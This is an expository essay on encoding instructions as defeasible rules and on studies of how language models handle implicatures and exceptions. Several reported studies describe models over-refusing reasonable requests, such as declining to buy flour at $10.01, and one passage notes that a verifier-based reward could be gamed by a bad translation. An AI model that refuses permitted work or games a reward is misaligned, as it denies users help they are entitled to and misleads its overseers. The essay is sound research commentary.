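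With these two steps, tools for temporal logic over finite sequences can analyse the program, including its exceptions. But Cabalar and colleagues note that no such translation into LTL exists for temporal formulas in general. Most instructions to a doorkeeper fit the restriction, since he can act only on what has already happened. "Let her in if she will be gone by six" does not fit, because it depends on what happens later.

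## Turning written instructions into defeasible rules

Every formula the doorkeeper has used stands for an English sentence, and somebody had to choose it. A translator who starts from "Admit visitors who have a badge" has to make four decisions:

- How much of the implied content to write down. She can write only the badge rule, B ⇒ₒ A, or add the no-badge rule, ¬B ⇒ₒ ¬A.
- Whether each rule is strict or defeasible. A strict badge rule would admit Ana during a fire, and a strict no-badge rule would leave the manager unable to take back what she implied.
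- Which exceptions to name. She may think of fires and forget gas leaks, or write "unless something prevents it" and list the obstacles elsewhere.
- Which rule prevails. An alarm rule does its job only if she ranks it above every rule that lets people in.

Two sensible translators can formalize the manager's instruction differently. One might write only the badge rule, because the manager said nothing about anybody else, while the other also adds the no-badge rule as a defeasible rule. When the manager says "Admit escorted visitors too", both add only E ⇒ₒ A.

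| Translation | Ben, after the first instruction | Ben, after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Badge rule only | no duty either way | admit |
| Badge rule and no-badge rule | keep out | no duty either way |

The two translations disagree about Ben both before and after the addition. If the translator who wrote the no-badge rule now ranks the escort rule above it, both translations let Ben in, but only hers keeps Cy out. Before the addition, the better translation was the one that matched what the manager had decided about people without badges, but we can't tell what that was from the manager's sentence.

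Experts disagree a good deal too. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when rules with the same meaning counted as the same. After they settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%, so much of the disagreement, though not all of it, was about vocabulary.

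Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, recommend a shared glossary and warn that coders leave out exceptions they find obvious, such as that a ban on running in a quiet area does not apply to wheelchair users. Someone who cannot run cannot break that ban, so Fuller's truck would have been a better example. As a check, coders encode test cases, decide the cases themselves, and compare their decisions with the program's output.

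In one test case, Mario poisons his brother with arsenic. Italian law punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, or with life imprisonment if the killer used poison or planned the crime. The coders first write the poison rule as if it were independent of the general rule. Mario then gets both penalties, because neither is the formal negation of the other. Someone has to add that the basic penalty no longer applies. The coders also add a rule that buying arsenic and poisoning someone with it amounts to premeditation, which Mario's lawyer might dispute.

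Such tests find a missing exception only if somebody thinks of a case that needs it. It also helps if the people who interpret a text stay in touch with those who encode it. Merigoux and colleagues found that in French agencies, lawyers settle the interpretation in a detailed specification, and programmers then work from that, often without looking at the statute again.

### Writing in restricted English

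Rule writers can avoid a separate translation by using a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English that a program can translate in only one way. Tiantian Gao compares several in *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning*. In Attempto Controlled English, for example, a prepositional phrase always modifies the verb, so "A customer enters a card with a code" means that the customer uses a code to enter the card. "Admit a visitor with a badge" would then mean that the doorkeeper should use a badge to admit the visitor, so the manager would have to write "a visitor who has a badge" instead. The program paraphrases each sentence so that writers can catch such misreadings, but it translates the sentences into first-order logic, which is monotonic.

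Processable English (PENG) allows defaults, which writers mark with "normally", "generally" or "typically", but suspending one is awkward. To stop "parents normally care about their children" from applying to absent parents, the writer needs a sentence that ends "then the parent abnormally cares about the child".

Gao proposes making every sentence defeasible unless the author marks it as strict. In this style the doorkeeper's instructions could be:

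1. If a visitor has a badge, the doorkeeper admits the visitor.
2. If a visitor has no badge, the doorkeeper does not admit the visitor.
3. (exception to 2) If a visitor has an escort, the doorkeeper admits the visitor.
4. (exception to 1, 3) If the alarm rings, the doorkeeper does not admit the visitor.

The manager's "I am not saying the others must stay out" becomes "If a visitor has no badge, then cancel 2." This switches off only sentence 2, so Cy must still stay out during a fire under sentence 4. The keyword "exception to" therefore corresponds quite closely to contradicting an implicature, and "cancel" to suspending one. But the author still has to make all four of the translator's decisions.

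Forgetting a keyword can have unintended results. In one of Gao's examples, a shop gives members $7.50 off seafood and employees $5.00 off, with at most one discount per product. John is both a member and an employee. Nobody has specified which discount prevails, so the program can justify neither, and John pays full price for his lobster. Mary is also a member and an employee, but she is on a blacklist that cancels the members' discount, so she gets the employees' $5.00 off her salmon. She gets a discount only because she is blacklisted, which the shop presumably didn't intend.

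Gao also models some scalar implicatures. For "Some students pass exam 1", the translation names two students. It records as facts that both are students and that one passed, and adds a defeasible rule that the other did not. If the speaker continues "in fact, all students pass", a strict rule overrides the defeasible one. However, the second student comes from the implicature, and because the translation records that student's existence as a fact, the student remains after the speaker cancels the implicature.

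Scales of predicates work similarly. On the scale "cute, beautiful, stupendous", "Mary is beautiful" strictly implies that she is cute and defeasibly implies that she is not stupendous. Gao covers only two quantifiers, "some" and "all". The approach does not derive "not both" from "or", so an author who means "not both" has to write "either … or". Conditionals are not on any of the scales, so sentence 1 would not produce sentence 2, and the manager would have to write down what she had only implied. Gao illustrates the proposal with worked examples but does not test whether people can write in this style.

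*Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) takes a similar approach to statutes. In its language, L4, rule writers add modifiers that state how each rule relates to others. The paper presents two encodings in classical logic and one in answer set programming, but its experimental software implements only one of the classical ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) likewise compiles chains of "unless" clauses into ordinary implications for a solver. These implications are monotonic, so adding an exception requires compiling the chain again.

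### Letting a language model translate

Most instructions already exist in ordinary prose, and translating them by hand is slow. According to anecdotal figures that Horner and colleagues quote, an experienced coder manages only four or five pages of law a day. They tested eight language models on the rules for handling complaints in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, in four steps:

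1. A language model splits the text into short snippets.
2. The experimenters give each model a snippet, three worked examples and instructions to define the atoms, find the if-then structure, identify obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and write the rules.
3. They ask of each snippet whether the rules cover all of it, and of each rule whether it has valid syntax, the right meaning, the right deontic label, suitable conditions and sensible names. A rule that fails one question gets no credit for the later ones, and incomplete coverage halves the snippet's score.
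4. They compare the results with 52 rules that experts had written for the same 22 snippets.

One of the best results came from a version of GPT-4o trained further on 44 other snippets. It produced 45 rules, of which 41 had the same conclusion as an expert rule and 36 also had the same conditions. So 80% of its rules were right, and it found 69% of the experts' rules. OpenAI's o3, without further training, also found 36 of the experts' rules but produced 57 rules in total. In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

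The comparison also counts some correct rules as mistakes. The Code requires suppliers to explain to any customer who asks for urgent treatment how they prioritise complaints. Some models included this rule, but the experts had left it out, so it lowered those models' scores.

Many errors concerned conditions and vocabulary. The experts consistently used one atom for complaints that a supplier can resolve within 15 days, but models wrote "resolveIn15Days" in one snippet and "resolvedBy15Days" in another, which a reasoner treats as unrelated. Cross-references failed for the same reason. A supplier may close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses, but no rule for those clauses established that it had complied, so the permission could never apply. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of earlier atoms, the models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong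 places.

The experiment does not test how to decide which rule prevails. Horner and colleagues left out priorities because the data rarely called for them, but priorities matter for one of their own corrections. In that example, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three clauses. A model wrote four permissions and a prohibition that applied when all four conditions failed. Horner and colleagues object that the prohibition needs only the condition that there is a complaint, because the permissions already create the exceptions.

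Their shorter version lifts the prohibition when the customer consents. But its permissions, like the unranked permission for escorted visitors, only block the prohibition, so the supplier is not strongly permitted to close the complaint. The model's version establishes the permission, but it prohibits closing the complaint only after somebody has shown that all four conditions fail. The shorter version with priorities added would be better than either.

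*DeonticBench* (2026) also has models translate rules into code for a solver and supplies a reference Prolog program for every case. All eleven models it tested did poorly on the hard cases, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, translated a whole set of university policies containing 1,663 sentences. Their system classifies each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition, writes it as a logical formula, and turns the formula into a constraint that a program can check against the university's records. It found 443 rules and classified 86.9% of them correctly. It wrote usable formulas for 351 rules but not for the other 92, mostly because the sentences were long or contained bulleted lists. It translated those 92 directly from English into constraints.

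The system's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on lease contracts, and its score for permissions was only 0.038. Leases often grant permission with "shall be entitled to", but the system identifies permissions by "may" and obligations by "shall".

PolicyKG records when one rule overrides another, such as when a registrar may waive a course prerequisite for a student in documented hardship. It found twelve such relations in the university's policies. But it stores them as annotations for a later program, and Kaewsawee and colleagues leave defeasible reasoning to future work. A checker that ignored the annotations would presumably report that a student with a waiver had violated the prerequisite rule.

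*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes extending Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions, and date calculations with explicit rounding rules. A language model would translate the law into this extended language, and a verifier would check the result for errors such as conflicting exceptions or cases without an answer. If the program failed, the model would receive the error message and try again. The verifier's results would also serve as rewards to train the model to write programs that pass.

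Heydari and Leowald illustrate the proposal with German procedural deadlines, the US Commerce Clause and a comparison of sanctions regimes, but they report no experiment. As evidence that models can do the translation, they cite a study in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. Valid syntax doesn't show that the code matched the law. A program that turns every visitor away has valid syntax, no conflicts and an answer for every visitor. If the reward depended only on such checks, a model could earn it with a bad translation. The verifier can also check assertions, such as "a visitor with a badge comes in on an ordinary morning", but somebody has to translate those correctly too.

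### What happens to the implied part

Neither Horner and colleagues nor Kaewsawee and colleagues set out to preserve implicatures, and their results suggest that the systems can lose even what a text states explicitly. For the clause about closing complaints, one translation contained the four permissions but left out the prohibition, which the Code states with the word "only". A translator that can miss the "only" in "Admit only visitors who have a badge" can hardly be relied on to supply it when the manager leaves it out.

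*PolicyKG* includes the rule that students may live off campus from the second semester, which implies that first-semester students may not. The formula that Kaewsawee and colleagues give for this rule permits every student to live off campus. They may have shortened it for display, but the published formula omits the semester condition, so it gives no basis for the implicature. The system also discards sentences without typical words for obligation or permission before it starts to classify. It might well discard "The side door is for staff", although most visitors would understand that sentence as a prohibition.

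Scoring can make this worse, because a model that captures an implicature scores lower than one that misses it unless the experts also write down what the text implies. Suppose a model translates the manager's first instruction as the badge rule and the no-badge rule, while the experts wrote only the badge rule. The comparison counts the no-badge rule as a mistake, just as it did the rule about urgent complaints.

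Of these approaches, only Gao's derives implicatures from what the author wrote, and it covers just a few scales. The others can at best preserve exceptions that the text states. Catala keeps Cy out only because it returns "no" by default, whether or not the manager implied anything.

Heydari and Leowald's verifier might be more useful here if the encoder avoided that convention. The instruction would then give "yes" for Ana and no result for Cy, which Heydari and Leowald would treat as a gap in the rules. The verifier couldn't determine whether the manager had meant to exclude Cy, but reporting the gap would give the translator a reason to ask her.

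## How language models handle cancellation and exceptions

Instead of translating her instructions into formal rules, the manager could give them to a language model in plain English and let it answer the door. OpenAI takes this approach in its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority in prose. A model needs no defeaters or abnormality predicates, because it has learned from many texts in which people take things back and make exceptions. But without formulas, there is nothing to build a proof from, so researchers can only find out how well a model handles cancellations and exceptions by testing it. The results so far depend a good deal on the task.

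### Giving up an implied belief

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests cancellation directly. Its dataset, ImplicatureX, dates from July 2026 and contains 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancels it. In 46 of them, a speaker says "some" and implies "not all". The other 225 come from newspaper articles (31), invented two-line dialogues (144) and real telephone conversations (50). In one of the telephone conversations, a speaker says that they live close to the golf course, which implies that they play there, but later cancels that implicature by adding that the house is taking up time.

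For each item, the researchers estimated how probable a model considered the implied belief, before and after the follow-up. They then calculated three measures. These are the results for the real conversations:

| Measure | What the model has to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature recognition | consider the implied belief more probable than its negation | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.78 |
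| Cancellation recognition | lower that probability after the follow-up | 0.84 (Qwen 3 32B, thinking mode) | 0.92 |
| Belief update | do both | 0.40 (Qwen 3 32B, thinking mode) | 0.72 |

On the invented dialogues, the best belief-update score was 0.76, against 0.90 for people. The models also included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The low score on real conversations comes mostly from failing to recognise the implicature. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance at this step, so Qwen 3 32B must have recognised fewer than half of the implicatures. It got both steps right for 40% of the items, which means it lowered its belief in at least four out of five of the implicatures it had recognised.

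Even when a model recognizes an implicature, it may rely little on what the speaker said. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked only whether the implied belief was true, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still accepted every "not all" conclusion. Most things are not true of all places or all people, so a model can do well on these items without considering the speaker. People probably also find such conclusions likely before the speaker says anything.

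In a second control, the researchers replaced the follow-ups with explicit ones, such as "I'm not saying that you could help". Models recognised more of the cancellations but mostly still fell short of a perfect score, except with "some" and "all". The researchers call these follow-ups negations, although this example only suspends the implicature, like the manager's "I am not saying the others must stay out". Their measure counts any drop in probability as a cancellation, so it can't distinguish suspending an implicature from contradicting it, which a doorkeeper must do.

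The third control varied whether the follow-up should weaken the belief, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. On the real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its view in 96% of cases when the follow-up was irrelevant, but updated correctly in only 32% when the follow-up should have weakened the belief and 32% when it should have strengthened it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. That may be right, but the test makes keeping them easier. A model counts as keeping its view if its probability stays on the same side of 50%, and a model that ignored every follow-up would score perfectly on the irrelevant ones. The researchers also estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers per question, so if it answered "True" all ten times at the start, no follow-up could raise the estimate.

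### Knowing when to ask

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, March 2026) tests how models act on what they have understood, using a game in which a model builds structures out of coloured blocks. An instruction might be to stack three blue blocks and then "stack two blocks" to the left of them. The builder naturally infers that these two are blue as well. Of the two speakers who give instructions, Pragmatic Pia leaves out the colour or number only when the builder's inference would be correct, while Literal Lisa also does so when it would be wrong. After each turn, the builder sees the structure the speaker intended, so it can learn not to rely on what Lisa seems to imply.

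GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all drew the inference without being told to. With Pia, they followed it in 98%, 88.8% and 92.4% of cases respectively. When Bila and colleagues asked the models how confident they were, the models gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, because Lisa's omissions were unreliable.

In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and each question deducted five. Asking guaranteed the right information, so a builder who asked could expect five points. Guessing scores better on average only if the inference is right more than three times out of four. The inference is always right with Pia, but with Lisa it is right in only four of the twelve incomplete instructions, so guessing loses more than three points on average. A sensible builder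 would therefore soon start asking Lisa and stop asking Pia. The models instead either asked too many questions of both speakers, or avoided asking and guessed.

### A bag of flour for $10.01

With exceptions, the literal instruction is clear, and the model has to decide whether to depart from it. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025, revised April 2026) compared models with 303 people in the United States on ten scenarios, each with a policy and six degrees of departure from it, for a total of 60 comparisons. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. At $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, while the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google mostly refused.

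People were also more willing to depart from a policy when the departure was small. If a pizza chain delivers only within ten miles, 59.6% of people would accept an order from 10.01 miles away, while 90.6% would refuse one from 25 miles away. Distance affected the models' answers much less. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 comparisons, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. The models included some built for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, and none was newer than 2025.

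Some of the scenarios are not clear cases of an exception. In one, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. One could argue that the shirt is still in its original condition, so the policy never ruled out this return, just as "No vehicles in the park" arguably never covered the truck on its pedestal. The 72.7% who accepted the return generally thought instead that it might break the policy, but that the customer wasn't to blame.

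DiSorbo and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to tell the model to use an ethical framework, which barely helped because the model used the framework to justify refusing. When asked to think as a consequentialist about the flour, for example, GPT-4o refused on the grounds that the friend might be upset about going a cent over budget. Another was to prompt the model to reason in steps, which reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

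Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, did much better. The researchers trained some models on people's yes-or-no answers and others on the answers together with people's explanations. The table shows the average gap from people's refusal rates in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Answers only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
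| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o a lot, even though it had only 50 per scenario, compared with 303 plain answers. But Gemini did slightly better without them, so the study's claim that explanations are critical holds for only one of the two models. The last row is more encouraging, because a model trained on one policy also applied other policies more as people do. Shuffling the degrees of departure, so that a model's answers about a small departure might be compared with people's answers about a large one, always made the match worse, which indicates that the model had not simply learned to refuse less.

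A better prompt may achieve some of this without training. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, told GPT-4o to identify the user's goal, decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. With this prompt, the model gave the answer Khan considered right in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 without it and 15 when told only to think step by step. The difference and the test are both small, and one person chose the right answers. GPT-4o's score of 16 without the prompt also makes it look much less rigid than it did with the flour, so how rigid a model seems depends partly on which exceptions the researchers choose.

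### Judging a breach and acting on it

Models' judgments are much closer to people's when the question is whether somebody broke a rule. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025, revised August 2026) used cases in which a rule's wording and purpose can conflict, including Hart's vehicles in the park. In another case, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's guide dog violates only the wording of the rule, while a naughty pet monkey violates only its purpose. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated how far they agreed that each person had broken the rule.

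Both wording and purpose affected the ratings given by people and by every model. The models might have seen the published cases in training, so Nunes and colleagues also wrote new ones. In the new cases, people unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to the wording, and so did all four models. Models that had only memorised answers would be unlikely to shift in the same direction. But on the published cases, the wording affected every model somewhat more than it affected people.

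Later experiments brought the number of models tested to 13. For most of the reasoning models, more reasoning made no detectable difference to how they applied rules. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss gave more weight to a rule's purpose when they reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that longer reasoning doesn't make newer models more literal.

These results need not conflict with the refusals to buy flour, because they concern a different question. A shopper who pays $10.01 can agree that she exceeded her friend's limit and still think she was right to do so. If we treat exceptions as defeated rules, whether the rule applies and whether to follow it are separate questions. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, judged breaches roughly as people did, but unlike them it usually treated a breach as a sufficient reason to refuse.

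In *Blind Refusal* (April 2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar found something similar in newer models. They wrote 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule and sent them to 18 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. In most cases there was a good reason to break the rule. For example, a workplace might have applied the rule retroactively, or the rule might have been sound but the user had a justified exception. The models failed to give usable help with 75.4% of these requests. With justified exceptions, they helped only 22.7% of the time. Yet in 57.5% of all cases with a good reason, they discussed whether that reason undermined the rule.

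Pattison and colleagues infer that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a response counted as discussing the reason to question the rule even if it rejected that reason, and the model that classified the responses found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Making an exception to your own instructions is also different from helping a stranger get round somebody else's, because the stranger gives only his side of the story.

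Making a model more willing to help does not by itself teach it to recognise exceptions. Grok-4 helped with 58% of the requests that had a good reason behind them, more than any other model, but also with 33.5% of those where the rule was fair and the user had no good reason to break it.

### When the policy states its exceptions

In the flour case, the model had to think of the exception itself. SafePyramid, a test published in June 2026, writes exceptions into the policy. In Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, a model reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, together with a policy for the chatbot, and has to list every rule that the chatbot violated. The policies contain three kinds of rule:

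- A base rule can be checked against the conversation by itself. For example, a chatbot that advises on using a named person's social media posts must say that this is not legal advice.
- An exception rule sets aside a base rule in certain circumstances and may impose another duty instead. If the user is under pressure from a deadline, the chatbot need not give the usual warning, but must tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves.
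- A conditional rule adds a requirement in certain circumstances. If the user says that the project is only for research and asks about location data, the chatbot must require written consent. Without it, a base rule that the chatbot would otherwise have obeyed counts as violated.

GPT-5.5 found the exact set of violations in 54.0% of cases when the policy contained only independent rules, and in 35.3% when it also contained exceptions and conditions. Claude Opus 4.7's figures were 58.1% and 30.4%. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies using invented concepts, GPT-5.5 found the exact set in only 12.9% of cases.

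GPT-5.5 may do worse on policies with exceptions only because they are longer, averaging about 29 rules compared with 16 for policies without exceptions. If a model judges each rule correctly 96.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all 16 right in about 55% of cases and all 29 right in about 34%. These rates almost exactly match GPT-5.5's results. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the 38% that the same calculation predicts for it on interacting rules, so exceptions seem to have caused that model extra trouble.

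Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. It then got slightly more cases exactly right with interacting rules (51.5%) than with independent ones (47.8%). So it can apply an exception once someone shows it which rules belong together. An encoder records this information when she adds priorities or places a rule in one of Catala's trees. Software that lets a model work through a task in stages may also supply some of it. On a smaller set of cases with interacting rules, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside the programming tool Claude Code raised its score from 33.3% to 41.1%.

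For most models, most errors involved exception rules when the rules interacted. According to Zhang and colleagues, models commonly apply an exception too readily, responding to a phrase that resembles its condition despite other evidence that the condition isn't met. This can make them too lenient, when they excuse a violation of the base rule, or too strict, when they report a violation of an exception rule that never applied. The finding comes from individual cases, and there is no count of how often models apply exceptions wrongly compared with how often they miss them.

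### Too rigid and too ready to make exceptions

The models in the flour example made too few exceptions, while those in SafePyramid often applied exceptions that didn't hold. GPT-5.5 is much newer than GPT-4o or o1, so perhaps newer models tend toward the opposite error. GPT-5.4's refusals in April 2026 are evidence against this, although those requests were of a different kind.

A more plausible explanation is that the models give too much weight to the wording of the prompt, which would produce the error that researchers observed in each task. If the policy states no exception, only the rule's wording matches the situation, but if it states one, a passing remark can match the exception. For example, a model given only the manager's instruction "Admit visitors who have a badge" might let Ana in while the alarm is ringing, because the instruction doesn't mention alarms. If the manager added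 "except when there is a fire", the same model might turn Ana away on an ordinary morning because she mentions last week's fire drill.

This is only a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to give the same models the same cases with and without the exceptions stated. The stakes probably matter too. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* includes a scenario in which a driver waiting at a red light sees somebody faint on the pavement ahead. The models were more flexible there than in most of the other scenarios, so their behavior in the flour case may not predict what they would do in a fire.

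If the conjecture is right, writing more exceptions into a prompt would replace some errors with others. The manager would do better to explain the rule's purpose and say what she doesn't want to count as an exception.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

All these scores depend on what the researchers counted as correct. For implicatures, ordinary people's judgement is a reasonable standard, because a speaker can only expect to convey what her hearers can work out. That standard is less convincing for exceptions. In the exception study, 79.1% of people would immediately give food stamps to a family whose income was a dollar over the limit. This shows that they are kind, and perhaps that the limit is too strict, but not that a welfare officer has the authority to ignore it. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the policy more closely.

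The measure also compares how often models and people refuse, which is an odd target when people disagree. About 60% of people would deliver the pizza to the customer 10.01 miles away. A model that always delivered it would agree with the majority but differ from people's refusal rate by 40 percentage points. To match that rate exactly, the model would have to refuse two out of five identical customers at random. A single decision-maker should treat identical customers alike, even though a group's decisions may vary in this way.

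*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026) found that models follow people's judgements of what is legally reasonable fairly well, but give more uniform answers than people do and favour governments and corporations more. This bias matters for exceptions because governments and corporations write many of the rules from which people ask to be excused. The uniformity also means that if a company uses one model to apply its rules at every entrance, the model will make the same mistake with every visitor in the same position.

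The other standards also have problems. In SafePyramid, three language models voted on whether each rule had been violated. Experts checked a sample and agreed with the votes more than 90% of the time, but nobody measured how well people would do on the task. Khan had decided in advance that a home assistant should switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes if the user asked it to during maintenance. The model refused, and Khan counted the refusal as its only error but praised it as the better decision.

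Sometimes there is no single right answer. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests models on a real retailer's policies, in cases where the wording has more than one valid interpretation. One interpretation may be no worse than another, and whoever wrote the policy could settle the matter. Likewise, the friend who asked for the flour knows whether $10 was a firm limit or a round number. A phone call would settle it, but the experiment allowed only "yes" or "no".
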